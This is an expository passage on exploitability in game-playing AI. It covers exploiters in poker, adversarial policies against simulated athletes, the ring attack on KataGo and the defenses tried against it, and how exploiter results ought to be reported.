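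The exploiter then calculates the expected winnings from folding, calling and a few bet sizes. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that nobody will bet again after the program's reply, and it chooses the action with the highest expected winnings under that assumption.

Lisý and Bowling checked the method on a player who always calls. The best response is to wait until all the cards are on the table, then bet the full 200 big blinds whenever a win is more likely than a loss. That happens in half the hands, and the bet wins three times out of four, which gives

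$$200 \times \tfrac12 \times \left(\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\right) = 50$$

big blinds per hand. What local best response found depended on the choices it had:

| Choices open to the exploiter | Winnings per hand |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 0 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, in all four rounds | 34 |
| The same bets in the last two rounds only | 49 |
| The same bets in the last round only | 50 |

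Every row tests the same opponent, whose true exploitability is 50, yet with the wrong settings the test gives it a perfect score. Allowing more bets doesn't always help, because the exploiter greedily bets everything as soon as it is ahead and does better when the rules of the test force it to wait.

The method found weaknesses in real poker programs that tournaments had not revealed. In the 2016 computer poker championship, the winning margin in each match among the top three programs was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Yet every program that Lisý and Bowling tested, including two of those three, lost several big blinds per hand to local best response, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75.

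The idea also works outside poker. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) used an exploiter of this kind in competitive Pokémon, where both players choose their moves at the same time. One version of the agent, which used a type of tree search, did reasonably well against fixed opponents. But the exploiter beat it whichever method the agent used to turn its search results into moves.

### Training an exploiter

A more general method is to train a new agent only to beat the frozen one. The frozen agent becomes part of the environment, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm works, without rules written for a particular game.

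Timbers and colleagues combined such training with tree search. Their exploiter uses the frozen agent's strategy to infer its hidden cards, and learns from the search results which lines of play are promising. In games small enough to calculate exact exploitability, the neural-network version found 86% of a random player's exploitability in Leduc poker and 94% in Liar's Dice.

They also ran it in Texas hold'em against simple players whose exploitability is known. It found 99% of a random player's exploitability, while local best response found only 65%. Against a player who always calls, it found 69% and local best response found 99%, so each method missed about a third of a large weakness that the other found almost completely.

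Both kinds of exploiter are legal strategies, and so the formula for exploitability already includes them in its maximum. If $e$ is any exploiter, then

$$u(e, \pi) - v \;\le\; \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v = \text{expl}(\pi).$$

An exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the exploiter fails to win, the agent may be hard to exploit, or the exploiter may just be weak.

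The chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues is a clear case of a weak exploiter. They trained their own version of AlphaZero, then trained an exploiter against several of its checkpoints. The exploiter learned to beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 steps or later. A curve of these results would make the agent look as if it had become robust, but the finished agent could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so better opponents existed. The researchers think the exploiter never won a game against the later checkpoints and so had nothing to learn from.

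The same doubt applies to any falling curve of exploiter results. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) presents Solly, an agent for the bidding game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained a separate exploiter in every seat against each of several frozen checkpoints and averaged its last ten evaluations, each of 1,000 rounds. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against the checkpoint with only 10,000 steps of training, and less and less against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the exploiters' own limits may also explain part of the decline. The study rightly calls its figures a lower bound on exploitability.

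### What to report about an exploiter

Because a failed attack is ambiguous, readers need a good description of the attack to judge a claim that an agent is robust. The description should give the exploiter's training budget and the agent's in the same unit, along with a curve of the exploiter's win rate during its training. If that curve is still rising at the end, more training would have raised the estimate of exploitability. The exploiter's budget can be large. For example, the attacks on chess and Go agents by Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialized AI processors for a day.

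Results for separate seeds are more useful than their mean. If four exploiters win 50% of their games and a fifth wins 90%, the agent has a serious weakness, although the mean is only 58%. The best result needs to be confirmed in new games, however, because luck tends to inflate the highest of several measured win rates, as it also does in measurements of forgetting. Without those games, the estimated lower bound could be higher than the true exploitability.

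The exploiter's starting point matters because an exploiter that always loses gets no learning signal. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the exploiter's network on games that the agent plays against itself. The exploiter can also start as a copy of the agent, which wins about half its games from the outset but may overlook the same strategies as the agent. Failures from both starting points are better evidence that the agent is hard to exploit than two failures from the same one.

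A report should also state the exploiter's algorithm, whether it searches, which actions it may take, and whether it can look up the agent's move probabilities. Because the two methods performed so differently in hold'em, it makes sense to use several types of exploiter and report the highest confirmed result. An exploiter's failure is stronger evidence that an agent is hard to exploit if that exploiter has already beaten an agent with a known weakness in the same game.

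Finally, measured exploitability can depend on how the agent chooses its moves. In the part of the game that its equilibrium solver had solved, *PokaiTrainer* calculated that a best response would gain 0.117 if the agent always chose its most probable move, but only 0.0004 if the agent sampled from its full set of move probabilities. Testing one version would therefore not reliably show how exploitable the other is, even though both use the same network.

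### Exploitability during training

A single exploitability measurement can't show whether an exploitable agent is stuck or still improving. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* looked for self-play runs in Kuhn poker that had leveled off at a noticeable exploitability. In one test, using an algorithm that minimizes regret across the whole game tree, average exploitability fell from 0.016 after 256 updates to 0.004 after 4,096, and none of the eight runs had stalled.

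The shape of an exploitability curve does give information about strength against unknown opponents. In the disc-game spiral, for instance, exploitability would have climbed towards its maximum along with the win rates. In the GARIP study, Savcı plotted an estimate of exploitability for naive self-play in four board games.

He froze the agent at several points in training and trained a new PPO exploiter against each frozen copy for 400 updates. The agents sampled their moves from their move probabilities, and games began from random openings. Without this variety, an exploiter could win every game by memorizing one winning line. The agents trained for 1,000 updates, or 10,000 in Hex, and the results are averages over eight seeds.

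| Game | Exploiter's win rate early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Shogi | 52% | 28% |
| Connect Four | 90% | 82% |
| Othello | 97% | 93% |
| Hex (11×11) | 93% | 93% |

In Animal Shogi, the rate fell steadily and was 35% at the halfway point. In the other games, agents trained by naive self-play remained easy to beat, even for an opponent with much less training.

High exploitability figures are more reliable than low ones, because an exploiter that wins proves the agent has a weakness. In Connect Four and Othello, an exploiter trained for 400 updates was able to beat an agent trained for 1,000. Savcı's explanation, cycling, is plausible, but the exploiter's results alone can't confirm it. An agent that has stopped learning or overfitted to itself would produce the same flat curve. A checkpoint table for the same runs would help distinguish these explanations.

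In Animal Shogi, the exploiter's 28% win rate is well below what a best response would achieve. Leaving draws aside, a copy of the agent would win about half its games against the agent, so a best response must win at least half. The 28% figure shows that an opponent starting from scratch could no longer catch up within 400 updates. At the first measurement, the agent had trained for only 250 updates, fewer than the exploiter. By the time the win rate had fallen to 28%, the exploiter had less than half as much training as the agent. Some of the fall probably comes from this change.

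That change can't explain all of the fall in the Animal Shogi curve, because it also took place in Connect Four and Othello, where the exploiters kept winning. An agent that only cycled through strategies should also stay about equally easy to exploit. The falling curve is therefore decent evidence that the Animal Shogi agent made real progress, but not that it has few weaknesses.

In Hex, exploiters won between 89% and 96% of games against agents from all five training methods in the study, even after 10,000 updates. Savcı concludes that PPO without search doesn't learn robust play on a board of that size. Because all the agents were so easy to exploit, the test can't show whether one training method is better than another.

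The study's main purpose was to compare ways of stopping the cycles. Three of the methods penalize the agent for moving away from a reference policy. The reference can be fixed, a snapshot replaced at intervals (as in R-NaD), or a running average of the agent's past parameters (Savcı's proposal). The table gives the exploiter's win rate at the end of training.

| Game | No reference (naive) | Fixed | Snapshot | Running average |
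|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |

(The naive figures differ by up to 3 points from those in the earlier table.)

A moving reference helped a lot in the two games where naive self-play had remained easy to exploit, but it made things worse in Animal Shogi, where naive self-play had not. The naive self-play agent for Animal Shogi was also stronger in direct matches, winning 59% of 2,048 games against the running-average agent and 67% against the snapshot agent. In this study, the shape of the exploitability curve correctly indicated which games needed a remedy.

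This result is useful, but it comes from one independent researcher's work on a handful of games. Savcı reports that an early run with two seeds and a narrower range of settings pointed to the opposite conclusion about which moving reference is more robust.

The results also seem to contradict those of Rudolph and colleagues, who found that PPO and the fixed-reference method did at least as well as R-NaD. But Savcı's board games, unlike the games Rudolph and colleagues used, have no hidden information. More importantly, Savcı's main comparisons used standard settings, whereas Rudolph and colleagues searched through 50 combinations of settings for every method and found that the bonus for randomness could change exploitability drastically. Naive self-play might do better in Connect Four after a similar search. Until someone tries it, Savcı's figures measure only how exploitable these particular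 agents were, not the best that naive self-play can achieve.

### When opponents are ordinary

Many agents will never play against a best response. For example, the developer of a program that plays casual users on a website may reasonably care more about its average result than about its result against a best response.

Results from the poker championship support this objection. Judged by exploitability alone, a player who folds every hand is better than some of the best programs in the world, even though that player loses steadily to anyone who stays in the game. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where an expert program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable.

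Savcı found that in a game with rare rewards, an agent that avoided all contact looked robust because the exploiter had nothing to attack. That was one reason for using board games, which always end in a result.

Safe play also wins less against weak opponents. In the Leduc matches described earlier, the near-equilibrium player won 70% less than a best response would have won from the same weak agent.

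These examples show that exploitability is a bad way to rank agents overall, but developers can still use it to limit risk. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built a Leduc player that tries to profit from its opponent's mistakes. It observes how the opponent deviates from equilibrium and prepares a counter-strategy that assumes the opponent will keep doing so only part of the time. Before using the counter-strategy, it calculates exactly how exploitable it would become, and rejects the strategy if the result exceeds a fixed limit.

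The trade-off can be very favorable. Against one opponent, a counter-strategy of this kind captured 46% of the gain available to a full best response and was only 6% as exploitable. A simpler player that used the same information about its opponents, but didn't check its own exploitability, was exploitable for 2.04 chips per hand, almost 14 times the limit. Exact checks are possible because Leduc is small. In a large game, enforcing the limit would have to rely on exploiters, which can miss weaknesses.

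Another way to treat exploitability is to ask how often a dangerous opponent will appear. Suppose agent A wins 60% of its games against ordinary opponents and 5% against those who know its weakness, while agent B wins 55% and 45%. If $q$ is the share of games against informed opponents, A has the better average as long as

$$0.60(1-q) + 0.05q > 0.55(1-q) + 0.45q,$$

which means $q$ below about 11%. For a program that plays only casual users, A may well be the right choice.

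But $q$ can change after release, because the agent stays frozen while its opponents keep learning. Anyone who can play it often enough can search for its weaknesses, as an exploiter does. Once someone publishes a winning method, as researchers who attacked Go programs did, others can copy it without any training of their own.

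## Strong agents whose curves did not show their weaknesses

Exploiters have exposed serious weaknesses in agents that looked strong by the usual measures. The best-documented cases are a group of simulated athletes and KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

### Winning by lying down

Bansal and colleagues had trained the athletes for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze these agents and used PPO to train exploiters against them. The exploiters had no access to the victims' parameters. Each exploiter trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as its victim. Training an exploiter took about eight hours on four processor cores.

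In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that trained with the runner stops it in 47% of games, so the two seem evenly matched. The exploiter stops it in 86% of games. It stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without any contact.

To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing the opponent's apparent position at a typical starting value. The blind runner lost to the normal blocker more often, in 78% of games, but it beat the exploiter in 99%, so the exploiter wins by influencing what the runner sees. The four agents also form a strategic cycle: the exploiter beats the runner, the runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blind runner, and the blind runner beats the exploiter.

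The exploiter won by finding a particular kind of unfamiliar behavior that made the runner fall. The runner could cope with most other strange behavior. Opponents that moved at random or not at all each won less than 1% of games against it. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and compared it with a statistical model of their activity in normal games. The activity was least typical in games against exploiters, and almost as atypical against random opponents.

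The attack worked better against some victims than others. In sumo wrestling, where a player who falls over loses, the exploiters learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One humanoid victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle its exploiter, but exploiters won only 62% and 45% of games against two other humanoids, less than the best ordinary opponents did. They did poorly against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because a four-legged opponent has fewer joints it can use to confuse its victim, but four-legged and humanoid bodies differ in other ways too.

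Retraining the runner against the exploiter cut the exploiter's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents largely prevented this forgetting, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose to 57%. New exploiters then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first exploiter had beaten the original runner, this time by tripping them.

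### KataGo's ratings

These athletes were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The network they attacked had trained on 56.6 million games, which they estimate took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor.

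KataGo's third official run ended in June 2020 more than 700 Elo points above its June 2019 run, according to the project's published history. Volunteers have continued the training on their own computers since November 2020. The project's website plots ratings based on games between KataGo's networks, which had played more than 2.1 million such games by November 2026. The project uses a variety of opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another.

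The project also allows for chance when it names its strongest network. In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, KataGo's developer David Wu explains that the site subtracts two standard deviations from each rating and picks the network with the highest resulting score. This reduces the effect of lucky wins, but it does not detect a weakness that no KataGo network exploits.

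Wang and colleagues linked KataGo's ratings to those of human professionals. They estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman when it searches about 128 positions per move. At 512 positions, its rating would be about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player at the time.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

The first exploiter trained for 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of KataGo's total, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the rules KataGo had trained with. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games.

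Without search, an older KataGo network lost every game to a program that made random legal moves, although it was the strongest KataGo network of its size. Later training largely removed this weakness, so robustness improved in some ways as ratings rose.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new one. It started against weak early checkpoints, moved on to stronger ones as it improved, and finally faced the latest network with more and more search. It learned to win by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe. It also beat the original KataGo, without the added rule:

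| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two win rates have margins of error of about ±12 points, but KataGo clearly remained vulnerable. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defense.

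Training the exploiter took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, already won 94% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used the passing rule and searched 4,096 positions per move. The exploiter trained on about one million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but each game took more compute than one in KataGo's training because KataGo was searching so many positions.

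The exploiter is nevertheless a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. If the Elo formula held, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it 623 points above KataGo. KataGo is rated above 4,500 at this search setting, so the exploiter would be rated above 5,100, far higher than any human.

The amateur beats the exploiter, the exploiter beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, so this strategic cycle includes both very weak and very strong players. The narrow top of Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top may describe the players who normally compete at KataGo's level, but KataGo still lost to a weak player of an unusual kind.

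For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stayed above 99%, and it often did not fall until one move before the capture. KataGo's prediction error was much higher in these games than in self-play. Training loss would not have shown this, because it is calculated from self-play games.

### Other programs and human players

The exploiter also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

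A person can use the weakness more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong Go player, learned the method by studying the exploiter's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine then won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. Other people have since used the method against several leading programs.

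Before KataGo lost to an exploiter, Timbers and colleagues had trained one that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65% of Go games when the copy searched 800 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with this much search, the copy's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

A weakness may also be specific to one checkpoint. As the passing exploiter trained against the latest KataGo network, its win rate against an older network fell to about 22%, even though the older network was weaker. A developer who retrains an agent therefore can't assume that an old exploiter will still reveal the agent's weaknesses.

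### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of its 50 games against a KataGo network that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it then won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

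In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense further and tried two others. By then, Wu had raised the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent. In February 2024, he also added positions from two of the team's new exploiters, but the team trained another exploiter that beat the updated network.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an exploiter in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest frozen exploiter and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. The exploiter then trained against the improved KataGo.

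For the third, the researchers trained a new program by self-play, using a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board step by step, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans when it searches 32,768 positions per move.

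New exploiters beat all three:

| Defense | Positions the defender searched per move | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special starting positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, exploiter from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained exploiter | 512 | 81% |
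| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The exploiter in the first row used 6% as much compute as its victim and exploited a new kind of mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gave away stones. The other exploiters all used variants of the ring attack. To a human player, these variants differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against.

The nine-round experiment shows that a record against past opponents can be misleading. With a modest amount of search, the final KataGo beat every exploiter from earlier rounds, losing only a few percent of these games. A table of these results would have shown steady progress and no forgetting, but KataGo lost 81% of games to an exploiter that had trained separately with less than 5% as much compute. In Miconi's terms, KataGo had made much more historical progress than global progress.

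The defense did make attacks harder. The separately trained exploiter won only 4% of games when the defended KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, while the original exploiter had won 97% against the undefended program at that setting. The exploiter from the last round did much better at high search settings, but it used 26% as much compute as the defended program.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed exploiter takes much less compute than training that exploiter. They think training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The difficulty is producing those attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as the defense in the nine-round experiment.

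### KataGo in 2026

The main KataGo project has since switched to transformers too. It released the first official version to support them in July 2026 and added them to the main training run in August. The project describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and by November one of them had the highest rating. The attacks described above predate these networks. The vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect the switch alone to remove the weakness, though a larger and better-trained transformer might behave differently.

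KataGo's own *Extra Networks* page warns that one network tuned for matches against superhuman opponents might be fragile and play badly when it is behind or in unfamiliar positions.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In 2026, it played Shin Jinseo, the world's best human player. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin received two extra stones and more thinking time to make the match roughly even. Shin won 2–1, apparently without using the ring attack. By contrast, Pelrine had beaten a KataGo program that started with nine extra stones. The two programs used different networks and settings, but the results still show how much knowing the weakness can help.

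### Searching for weaknesses in other games

Developers can also search for situations an agent handles badly, without training a new opponent to create them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this for TiZero, a strong program for simulated football. The method groups situations by which of 160 areas of the field the ball is in. For each area, it repeatedly alters the players' positions and keeps the situations in which another program would do much better than TiZero. The resulting map of weaknesses includes mistakes with the offside rule. It covers more kinds of failure than a single exploiter, which may stop exploring once it finds one way to win.

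*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, May 2026) tests a different kind of weakness. An adversary removed some of an agent's legal actions before the agent chose one, so a poker agent might be unable to raise with a strong hand. The adversary learned which actions to remove, and Kujur compared it with removing actions at random. The agents first trained normally by self-play, then continued training while actions were missing. The table gives their average winnings per hand in Leduc poker and three versions with larger decks.

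| Situations the agent can face | All actions available | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Losses under learned removal were 2.2 times as large as under random removal in the smallest game and 4.8 times as large in the largest. The ratio grew mostly because random removal did less harm in the larger games. In a separate test in ordinary Leduc, both methods removed actions in the same number of situations. The agent still lost 2.32 per hand under learned removal, compared with 1.03 under random removal, so the choice of situations matters as well as their number.

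Removing actions changes the rules of the game, so these losses do not measure exploitability in ordinary poker. Even a perfect player could lose heavily if it couldn't bet or fold when it needed to. The results matter to developers whose agents may lose abilities after release, for example when a robot's motor fails.

### Was the attack fair?

The Go exploiters had two advantages that an ordinary opponent lacks. KataGo stayed frozen while they played up to a million games against it, and they could look up what its network would do in any position. These advantages probably helped them find the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

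Exploiting the weakness takes much less access than finding it, as Pelrine's games showed. Attacking a frozen victim is also realistic, because anyone can download a KataGo network and practice against it. A developer could make attacks harder by limiting access to an agent or updating it as opponents learn, but neither measure would show up in the agent's training curve.

KataGo remained superhuman on average, and its ratings were good evidence of how it would do against other strong programs and people who play normally, but poor evidence of its worst result against any opponent.

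### Self-play or the network?

The weakness might come from the neural network and have little to do with self-play. Wu suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the defenses, also suspected convolutional networks but withdrew the idea after the transformer lost too. In the same discussion, Wu confirmed that the attack on the transformer was still a version of the ring attack.

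The transformer result is good evidence that convolutional networks alone don't explain the weakness. The original exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 positions per move, far more than one would expect from a player that loses to amateurs. But KataGo and the transformer both learned by self-play and used deep neural networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-play or deep networks matter more.

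Self-play could plausibly preserve this weakness, because if both players wrongly treat a ring-shaped group as safe, neither will try to capture it, and no loss will correct the mistake. The passing attack provides some direct evidence that the problem was a lack of experience. The exploiter's network was much smaller than KataGo's but of the same general type, and it predicted the results of these games almost perfectly. So a network of this type can learn to judge such positions if it trains on them.

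The failed defenses suggest that the network matters too. KataGo saw many examples of the ring attack during training, yet it still lost to variants that a human amateur would recognize as the same trick. If missing experience were the whole explanation, the examples should have helped more. Tseng and colleagues also mention that a network combining convolutional and transformer parts, trained to imitate existing games, misjudged some ring-shaped groups. This is only weak evidence that self-play isn't to blame, because some of the games it imitated came from programs that had learned by self-play.

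A clearer test would be to train identical networks with equal compute, some by ordinary self-play and others against a more varied population, as in PSRO. Researchers would then train new exploiters against each network, using the same budget. If only the self-play networks lost badly, the training method would be the main cause. If all of them lost to similar attacks, the network's limited ability to generalize would more likely be the cause, although population training might also have failed to find the attack.
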